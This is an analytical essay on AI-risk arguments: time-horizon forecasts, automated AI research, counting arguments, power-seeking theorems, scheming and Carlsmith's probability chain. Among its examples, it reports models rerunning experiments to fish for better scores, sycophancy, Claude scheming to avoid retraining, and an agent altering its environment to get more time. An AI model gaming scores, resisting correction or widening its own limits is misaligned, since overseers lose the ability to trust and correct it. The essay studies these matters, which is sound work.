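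In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected that the forecasters had little evidence for the shape of the curve or for the figure of 10%, and that the curve made the forecast almost insensitive to how capable AI already was. The figures above are similarly insensitive. Suppose today's best models could manage only 27 seconds of human work instead of 27 hours. With steady doublings, a working year's task would be 65 months away instead of 22. On the shrinking curve, it would be 31 months away instead of 17, and the curve would still reach infinity after 36 months. The forecast changes so little when its main input changes by a factor of 3,600 because it is mostly a consequence of the curve.

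The forecasters answered that the horizon's growth has to speed up at some point. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. They also argued that extra length adds fewer new difficulties when a task is already long. Someone who can run a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year project, but someone who can only follow a ten-second instruction may lack most of the skills for an hour's work.

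This argument is a good defence of the curve's shape, but it doesn't support the figure of 10% or any particular date, since the curve could bend upwards in 2027 or in 2060. An infinite horizon means only that the AI doesn't fail at tasks just because they are long, which is also true of many people.

The group accepted some of titotal's corrections, and in December 2025 it replaced the model with a new one that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than the old one had. But Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the original scenario. That supports the scenario's dates, but a forecast can be right about the first two years for reasons unrelated to a 10% shrinkage.

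METR's own record only weakly supports the claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about 6.5 months over the whole period since 2019 and about 4.3 months since 2023. The later figure of 3.6 months may not be a further drop, because *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, had already put recent growth at tenfold a year, which also means doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. That slowdown hasn't appeared. The record since then looks more like a steady fast trend than one that keeps getting faster, although METR has changed its tasks and the estimates have wide margins of error.

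### How much of the loop has closed

Chalmers's premises no longer have to rest on analogies alone, because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimates the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI and reports seeing no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations.

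Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. In her own account, AI also has to help more and more just to hold progress at its new pace, as researchers use up the easy ideas. Davidson considers accelerating progress more likely than he did before METR's report, but writes that it "could go either way". He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration, which he thinks is already more than society could handle.

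The threshold calculation assumed that AI did all the research, which was not the case in 2026. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can never go more than ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of how much AI could do alone. Epoch AI, a research group, gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new training method. The aim was to match a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods.

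Both models also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score, which one described as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People then had to check everything, which used up some of the time that automation was supposed to save. This evidence comes from a single task, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. Two newer models did better, but their training data probably included the answer, and they still didn't match it.

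A machine could write code very well and still slow the cycle of self-improvement if it were bad at choosing what to write. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks but do worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent acceleration may be limited to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where training is easier because a computer can check the answer. Chalmers anticipated this difficulty, writing that programming ability might reinforce itself without improving other abilities, in which case the explosion would be real but narrower than people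 expect.

The most dramatic figures of 2026 concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times faster. A feedback loop might produce this kind of acceleration.

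The same pattern could also come from catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the published scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, but expresses doubt about it.

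The choice of measure also matters. On 5 December, METR researchers discussed why OpenAI's loss had broken its trend when two broad indices of AI capability had not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports their suggestion that models differ in how well they use a long output. Kaplan adds that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Chalmers warned in 2010 that for any measure of intelligence that explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one that doesn't. A sevenfold change in the slope of one curve is therefore weak evidence of an explosion unless abilities people care about also improve faster. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly again. If AI is driving the improvement, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster, and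 other companies that had no two-year backlog should show similar changes.

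## From not knowing an AI's goals to expecting bad ones

Rapid improvement would make an AI more capable, but it wouldn't determine the AI's goals. Nobody can yet choose a future system's goals precisely, and some arguments for catastrophe seem to need no other premise. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes the pattern they follow. In this pattern, the first claim is that a superintelligent AI will end up with one of a huge range of possible goals, and that humanity could survive only a small fraction of them. The conclusion is that the AI's goal will probably be fatal to humanity unless there is good reason to think that training favours that fraction.

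The step from not knowing an AI's goals to expecting bad ones is a counting argument, which infers that something is likely because most of the possibilities are of that kind. A count of possible goals gives a probability only if someone also assumes how likely each goal is. Ignorance doesn't supply that assumption, so the argument needs more than its very modest-sounding premise that nobody knows what the AI's goals will be.

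### How to divide the possibilities

People usually get from not knowing an AI's goals to expecting bad ones by using the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. This works for a lottery because the organisers built the machine to give every ball the same chance. It works much less well when nobody has built in equal chances and there are several ways to list the possibilities.

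Philosophers illustrate the problem with a factory that makes cubes, an example associated with Bas van Fraassen. Suppose we know only that the cubes' sides are at most 2 centimetres long. How likely is the next cube to have sides no longer than 1 centimetre?

| Quantity treated as equally likely to take any value | Full range | Range for the smaller cubes | Probability of a smaller cube |
|---|---|---|---|
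| Length of a side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing about the factory has no reason to prefer one row to another.

An AI's possible goals are hard to list, and if each category of goal is treated as equally likely, the probability that the AI is safe depends on how the goals are divided. Dividing them into "safe" and "dangerous" gives a probability of one half. Splitting "dangerous" into making paperclips, counting sand and painting adverts on the moon lowers it to one quarter, and splitting "safe" into a thousand kinds of helpfulness raises it to nearly one.

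The principle of indifference is sometimes reasonable. If someone leaves an umbrella on a train that carried 300 passengers, it would be strange to feel sure that it belonged to the man in seat 12. But passengers are an obvious unit to count, and each of them could have brought an umbrella. A counting argument about AI needs a similarly good reason for its choice of unit.

### A theorem about keeping options open

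Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they presented at a conference in 2021, gave "most goals" an exact meaning. Here is their method, on a slightly simplified version of their example:

1. Draw a map of the places an agent can reach. From the start, it can shut down for good, go left to a region with one place where it can stay, or go right to a region with two. It can't come back.
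2. Give each place a reward, and assume an ideal agent that always earns the highest possible average reward in the long run. Suppose shutdown is worth 3, the place on the left 2, and the two on the right 1 and 0. This agent shuts down.
3. Shuffle the same four numbers among the four places. There are 24 arrangements.
4. Count how often each move is best. The 3 falls on shutdown in six arrangements, on the left in six and on the right in twelve.

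Avoiding shutdown is therefore best in 18 of the 24 arrangements. The theorem defines "most" by this kind of count. One move beats another for most reward functions if, for any starting set of numbers, at least as many shuffles favour the first move as favour the second.

The region on the right contains a copy of the region on the left, with something extra. The proof uses this to pair each arrangement that makes going left better with a different one that makes going right better, found by swapping the matching places. Arrangements that favour left therefore never outnumber those that favour right. The original paper's guarantee covered only half the arrangements, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guarantee for avoiding shutdown on this map to three-quarters. Larger maps could give more extreme results. In the video game Pac-Man, a player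 who dies at once reaches a single final state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands, and the 2022 paper suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

The theorem is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would resist being switched off only if it had a human-like fear of death. The agent on the map has no fear, and most shuffles still lead it to avoid shutdown. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting shuffles equally is a choice, because some reward functions are likelier than others and designers usually try to specify a good one. They also prove their result only for ideal agents, and trained systems are rarely ideal.

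### Whether the shuffles matter

Thorstad argues that we can learn very little about a particular agent by shuffling its values. The agent that values shutdown at 3 will shut down, no matter how many shuffles would have made it do something else. The shuffles matter only if its designers could easily have given it one of the shuffled sets of values by mistake.

Thorstad doubts that they could, and compares the agent with a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Thorstad values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange the values so that a crime ranks highest, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

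Thorstad also objects that the same counting can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of places that the agent can move around in but never leave, where all it can do is something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has a thousand places and the rest of the map still has three, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in 99.7% of shuffles. By the earlier reasoning, most agents would then choose to count sheep forever. Thorstad sympathises with the reply that a sensible agent would see a thousand nearly identical places as a single option, but points out that this reply gives up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. As in the cube factory example, the answer depends on how finely someone divides the harmless possibilities.

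An earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), made two further objections. One is that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so they show at most that designers should use some judgement. The other, the "wise fool" problem, is that the theorems describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but model them with simple reward-seeking, which captures only part of human thought. The first objection is much stronger, because sophisticated thinking needn't change an agent's goals, as Häggström argued against Müller and Cannon.

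### What random desires would lead to

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the counting argument's assumption and asks what follows. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a number for how much she wants it. These numbers all have the same expected value and are independent of one another.

If Sia has two options with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is slightly more likely to prefer options that leave less to chance. Suppose she can choose one of two certain outcomes or toss a coin between two others, and her desires for all four follow the same bell curve. Her desire for the coin toss is the average of her desires for its two possible outcomes, so it is less likely to be very strong. She chooses the coin toss about 30% of the time and each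 certain outcome about 35%.

Gallow finds two other biases, towards Sia keeping her present desires and towards choices that leave her more choices later. He finds none towards survival, resources or power as people ordinarily understand it. If Sia is disruptive, staying alive might leave more to chance than dying. And if all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk quickly, stopping to gather resources would only slow her down.

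Gallow's results remove a reason for thinking that random desires lead to power-seeking, but they don't show that random desires are safe. If Sia's desires were random and she could either kill everyone or leave them alone, she would choose to kill them half the time.

Tarsney studies a similar "random agent" and finds more support for convergence. If one option lets the agent do everything another would and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the additional abilities would help with any goal, as extra money roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney thinks this applies to survival, because a dead agent can only let events take their course, while a living one can do that or intervene.

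Under Gallow's assumptions, that last step doesn't follow. He describes outcomes in enough detail to include Sia's choices, so a world in which she is dead differs from one in which she is alive and idle, and she might care about the difference. The two philosophers disagree about survival largely because only Gallow treats these as different outcomes.

Even on Tarsney's account, an agent in practice can rarely gain some possibilities without giving up others. For example, taking a job in Paris means turning down one in Rome. When two options open up different possibilities, Tarsney sometimes can't rank them by power without knowing what the agent wants. The ranking is more useful for an agent with a realistic chance of near-absolute power.

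Critics have also objected to how Gallow draws desires, because an agent that wants one thing will probably want similar things too. Gallow has answered that he chose the most natural method he could think of, and has reasonably asked which method the critics would use instead. His claim that agents are biased towards keeping their present desires is also disputed, because *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

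### Counting schemers

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping changes that improve its score, so its goals are not drawn at random. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the researcher Joe Carlsmith considers whether this process might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training only because it plans to gain power later.

Carlsmith describes a strict counting argument. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well, while a schemer could have almost any goal, since it behaves well for strategic reasons. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore score well, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more convincing. In this version, there just seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out.

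Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They cite a network that other researchers trained to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to answer those 992 correctly and the rest arbitrarily has about 430 million digits, and virtually all of those ways give wrong answers to new problems. Yet networks trained like this do get new problems right.

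Bad networks are possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. These networks were often very similar internally to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Training is much more likely to produce some networks than others, so counting the possible networks without accounting for this predicts the wrong result.

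This defeats the strict argument as Belrose and Pope state it. Several readers, including the researcher Evan Hubinger, defended a corrected version. The original count treats every pattern of answers as equally likely, but many more settings of a network produce a simple pattern, such as correct addition, than a complicated one. Anyone who counts settings instead will expect networks to generalise, but might still expect schemers, because "pursue whatever goal happens to be stored here" is a short instruction and most of the goals that could be stored there would be bad for people.

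Another reader objected that counting possibilities is irrelevant once simplicity determines how much each one weighs. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, a guess of about 60% for its bias will be very nearly right, even though almost every possible guess is wrong. So the corrected argument depends on what training favours. Belrose and Pope doubt that it favours networks with a separate slot for a goal, because such a network would have to maintain abilities that are useful only for goals it doesn't have.

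Adding and scheming clearly differ in one respect. A network that has only memorised its sums fails on the first new one it gets, but a schemer, like Karnofsky's patient AIs, would go on behaving well.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AIs will start scheming of their own accord at 0.1% or less. Their reply to the counting argument can't support a figure that low, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. They also briefly offer some reasons to think it is unlikely. For example, a schemer would need to change its behaviour suddenly in response to small cues, which networks tend to avoid. Those reasons would have to be very strong to justify such a low estimate.

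### The analogy with evolution

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI compare training with natural selection. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it gave them a desire for sex rather than for descendants, and people later invented birth control. Training likewise rewards an AI for what it does, and might leave it with desires its makers never intended.

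The book's online material makes the point without appealing to evolution, using the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, any of which could get the barn painted. A more intelligent version might pursue them in ways that have nothing to do with barns. This argument also relies on there being many possible desires, but it is better than merely counting them, because training would have rewarded every desire on the list.

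The blogger Bentham's Bulldog objected that developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead. They can train an AI in unfamiliar situations, check whether it still behaves well and correct it if it doesn't, much as a breeder selects for tameness. Harms, who works on alignment at MIRI, agrees that an intelligent designer is an important difference, but doubts that developers will anticipate enough of the situations an AI could face. Human desires evolved in an environment without condoms, and he thinks almost nothing in a language model's training prepares it for, say, a copy of a human mind that has edited itself to want only to do accounts. He adds that training, like evolution, acts on behaviour rather than directly on what an agent cares about.

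Evolution proves that selecting for a result can produce minds that want something else, but it is only one case, and it doesn't show how often this happens or how badly it turns out when someone is watching for it. A small experiment mentioned by one of Belrose and Pope's readers bears more directly on that. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. When they moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training runs, it learned to go for the coin. The first result is what the barn passage would lead us to expect, while the second supports the Bulldog, although the researchers knew which mistake they were correcting.

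### What trained models have done

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. This is fair to the extent that they make few predictions about today's models, but the arguments above do lead to different expectations about the faults in trained models. If training produces almost random goals, the faults should have little to do with what developers rewarded. If it instils whatever correlated with reward, the faults should closely resemble the intended behaviour. And if models generalise as well as Belrose and Pope think, serious faults should be rare and become rarer as training becomes more varied.

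Harms says that OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic as a direct result of training on human approval. This fits the barn passage very well, because sycophancy is about as close as a language model can come to wanting approving looks. But it is poor evidence for random goals, because pleasing people is so close to helping them. It also doesn't show what a far more capable sycophantic system would do. Such a system might only tell people what they wanted to hear, or it might secure their approval in ways that no current model could attempt.

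The models that tried to get high scores by luck in Epoch AI's test were also pursuing something close to the intended goal, since the score was supposed to measure success. The result is evidence against the most optimistic view of how well training generalises, but pursuing a score on one task is very different from pursuing power.

Harms also points to an incident in which Anthropic's Claude schemed to protect itself from training it didn't want. Of the findings here, this is the closest to what Carlsmith warns about, and it matches the bias towards keeping present desires that Gallow found. But the count of possible schemers relied on the assumption that a schemer could want almost anything, and the incident doesn't show that Claude's goals were strange, since a model that resists retraining could be defending good values or bad ones. Either way, if a stronger model resisted retraining,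 developers might find it harder to correct a mistake in its goals.

Harms gives the milder example of Sakana's "AI Scientist", a system for automating research that altered its own environment to get more time to work. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, since more time helps with almost any task. The attack by OpenAI's agents was far more serious, and someone who expected training to generalise reliably would not have predicted it. But the attack doesn't show whether the agents wanted power for any further purpose, or whether a more capable system would be more or less restrained.

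The two sides also disagree about what the absence of bad behaviour shows. The Bulldog argues that if training produced catastrophic goals by default, today's models would already be seriously considering a takeover in their written reasoning. Harms doesn't expect this yet, because thinking about world domination earns no reward in training and current models have a poor grasp of their own situation. If he is right, the absence of bad behaviour so far fits both views almost equally well.

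More capable models will understand their situation well enough to scheme if they are inclined to, which should make the question easier to test, but they will also be better at recognising a test. Harms thinks that training an AI to behave well when it knows it is being tested achieves little more than training it to say that it would never kill anyone. The researchers who moved the coin did not have this problem, because their agent was not aware that it was in an experiment.

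## Multiplying the stages of a long argument

An AI with harmful goals would cause a catastrophe only if several other things also went wrong. One way to estimate the risk is to treat these as stages, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities together. The answer is often only a few per cent, even when every stage seems fairly plausible. Some people think this accurately reflects how much has to go wrong, while others think the method would make almost anything look unlikely.

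### Judging a stage as if the earlier ones had happened

The multiplication follows the chain rule of probability. For three stages, A, B and C:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

As with Dung's premises, this works whether or not the stages are independent. The difficult part is estimating the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a company receives 100 applications, interviews 20 people and hires 10. An applicant has a 20% chance of an interview, and an interviewee has a 50% chance of a job, which makes 10% overall. Someone who hasn't seen the records might guess that only 15% of applicants are good enough for the job, multiply 20% by 15%, and get 3%. The 15% could be accurate for applicants in general, but the company interviews the best of them, so the right figure for the second stage is the success rate among interviewees.

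Nobody has such records for AI. A reader who doubts that developers would ever release a power-seeking system has to imagine that they did, work out what sort of developers and governments would let that happen, and then judge how likely the next stage is in that world.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, such as science or military strategy, that make plans, and that understand what they would gain by having power over people. Each probability below supposes that all the earlier premises are true. By 2070:

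1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do over a trillion dollars' worth of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
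6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40% because training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it, and because testing would expose many faulty systems before release. He finds the fourth premise much more plausible if the third is true, since people would then be building systems that look safe but aren't. He gives the fifth premise 40% as well, because the world could still recover from a trillion dollars of damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

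He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He also calls his numbers unstable. When he tried optimistic and pessimistic figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, but modest increases would be enough, such as raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%.

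A dozen people reviewed the report, Thorstad and Tarsney among them, and Carlsmith collected their comments in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The company Good Judgment later recruited 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, to do the same. One of the most pessimistic responses came from Nate Soares of MIRI, who made some quick guesses of his own in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

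| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. A trillion dollars' damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

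The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. But they were far less pessimistic about what happens after dangerous systems exist, and their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Part of that gap is philosophical, since the last premise is about how bad it would be if AI systems took over for good.

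When the superforecasters estimated the overall risk directly, they put it at 1%, five times the product of their answers for the individual stages. Breaking the question into stages may have pushed their figures too low. But each percentage in the column is a group's median answer, and the product of those medians need not equal the group's median estimate of the overall risk.

### Soares's objection

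Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises: people will be able to build such systems, safe ones will be much harder to build, and the unsafe ones will cause an existential catastrophe. He gave these probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

The first premise contributes very little to this gap. Soares's figure for it is 1.3 times Carlsmith's, while his figure for the second is 2.7 times and for the third nearly five times. Soares is this pessimistic partly because he thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so people would probably get no warning on that scale. He also thinks people would waste a warning if they got one. He points out that Covid-19 cost trillions of dollars and governments still hadn't banned experiments that make viruses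 more dangerous.

Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that this might change people's minds, but thought an AI was unlikely to be capable of that much harm without being capable of more.

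Soares also criticized the method. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each stage a probability near one half. Multiplying six such probabilities gives 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected this habit.

Carlsmith's shorter version is some evidence against that. If the number of stages largely determined the answer, halving the number of premises should have raised it a lot, but it stayed at 5%. This isn't a very strong test, though, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent. Soares's own total fell from 77% to 69% when he went from three premises to six, and he took this as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

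He suggested that anyone who writes the case for catastrophe as a chain should write the case for survival as one too. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 if it has at least 20 years to prepare, if alignment is fairly easy, and if researchers are competent about it. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. If so, the 22.5% is a minimum, just as the 5% is a minimum for catastrophe, and both can be right because the remaining 72.5% isn't assigned to either outcome.

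### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky had already named this complaint the multiple stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to get through, from the early "free-for-all" to the "endgame" at the party's convention. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of getting through each one.

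By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put that chance at about 75%. Trump won the nomination.

Yudkowsky defined the multiple-stage fallacy as listing the stages an event has to pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities to get a small number. He thinks it usually involves three errors.

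People often fail to judge each stage as if the earlier ones had happened. Silver knew the chain rule, but Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. A Trump who had already won several states would be a much stronger candidate. People who try to allow for this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing it would.

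They also forget that an event may not need every stage. Trump collected so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's last stage never took place.

The third error is to avoid extreme probabilities. To match the markets in March, a forecaster might have had to give Trump a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance at the convention. Anyone who has read about overconfidence would hesitate to give numbers that high. But a forecaster who never goes above 70% can make any event look unlikely by adding stages, and a sceptic has a reason to add them.

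Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure might have been reasonable in advance. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, though from only one election, because it suggests that Silver hadn't considered how good a candidate Trump would have to be to get as far as March.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Kaufman had multiplied probabilities to get a low chance of success, and Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his figures were conditional, as he had said in a footnote. For example, he had thought it unlikely that running a copy of his mind would be too expensive,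 because a civilisation able to make the copy would probably have very cheap computers.

He had left out other routes because he considered them far less likely than the main one. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up, so he wasn't looking for reasons to say no. He admitted that his first version mistakenly had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

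A reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that it is still hard, when making dozens of separate estimates, to keep accounting for why the earlier stages went well. Kaufman gave about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to the point of revival. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and well funded, and that would improve the chances at most of the later stages.

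Kaufman's best defence of the method is that businesses use it successfully. An online shop estimates what share of visitors will look at a product, what share of those will put it in a basket, and what share of those will pay. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But the shop can measure these conditional shares by counting the people who reach each stage, whereas Carlsmith had no earlier takeovers to count. The example shows that the chain rule works with good inputs, which Yudkowsky doesn't dispute, but it doesn't show whether people can supply good inputs from imagination.

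### Stages that share a cause

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all possible worlds are careless about AI and half are careful. Disaster occurs only if five stages all happen. Each stage has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Nobody knows which kind of world this is, so each stage on its own has a 50% chance.

| Stage | Chance, ignoring earlier stages | Chance, given all earlier stages |
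|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 3% | 30% |

The right-hand column rises because passing each stage is evidence that the world is careless. Nine-tenths of the worlds that pass the first stage are careless, so the chance of passing the second is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After two stages the world is almost certainly careless. As a check on the total, half the worlds have a 59% chance of passing all five stages (0.9⁵) and the other half have almost none, which gives about 30% overall.

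A forecaster who remembers to adjust may still adjust too little. Moving only halfway, to 66% at the second stage and about 70% after that, gives 11%, little more than a third of the right answer.

The error is large here because the two kinds of world differ so much. If the chances were 60% in careless worlds and 40% in careful ones, each stage would still look like 50%, but the true total would be only 4.4%. A critic who says Carlsmith's figure is badly wrong for this reason therefore has to name something that strongly affects most of his premises.

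Soares thinks the stages usually do have a shared cause. If events have already followed the first few stages of a list written in advance, whoever wrote it was probably right about how things work, and the later stages should become much more likely. Carlsmith agreed in principle, and suggested rapid growth in AI capability and general government incompetence as possible shared causes. He also said he had considered raising his figure for the fifth premise, because a world where AI does a trillion dollars' worth of damage is more likely to be one where it can go further.

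But he saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when powerful AI arrives. He also thinks some claims do need many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, multiplying the probabilities is the right response.

One stage can also make the next less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster would frighten people, who might then shut the systems down. But it would also show that they had ignored smaller warnings, which suggests they might mishandle a large one too. The fourth premise could therefore make the fifth either more or less likely, and multiplying unadjusted figures might overstate the risk as easily as understate it.

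### Bentham's Bulldog and the five ways out

The same dispute broke out again over Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who compared AI training to breeding for tameness, agrees that the danger is serious but thinks the book far too confident. He listed five ways in which humanity might escape, each on the supposition that the others had failed:

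1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
2. Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
3. Researchers find better methods that do (70%).
4. An AI does something frightening before it can take over, and people shut it down (60%).
5. The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Disaster requires all five to fail, and the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He pointed out that even someone who gives each failure a 90% chance should put the chance of disaster at only 59%.

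He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He thought Silver had overlooked that a candidate who passes three stages will very likely pass the rest, but that an AI could be misaligned and still fail to kill everyone. Harms replied that saying "given the earlier stages" doesn't guarantee that the figures reflect those stages, and went through the list to show where they don't.

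The first escape, he argued, isn't really an objection to the book. The book's title is a claim about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence, and the Bulldog's 10% includes the possibility of a worldwide ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares want. Leaving that stage out raises the answer only slightly, to 2.9%.

The second rests on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Harms objected that this teaches a model to say what its raters approve of, so a model rated by slaveholders would learn to defend slavery. A reader pointed out that the Bulldog was probably using the term loosely for all of today's methods, and Harms conceded that much of this part of his reply might then fail.

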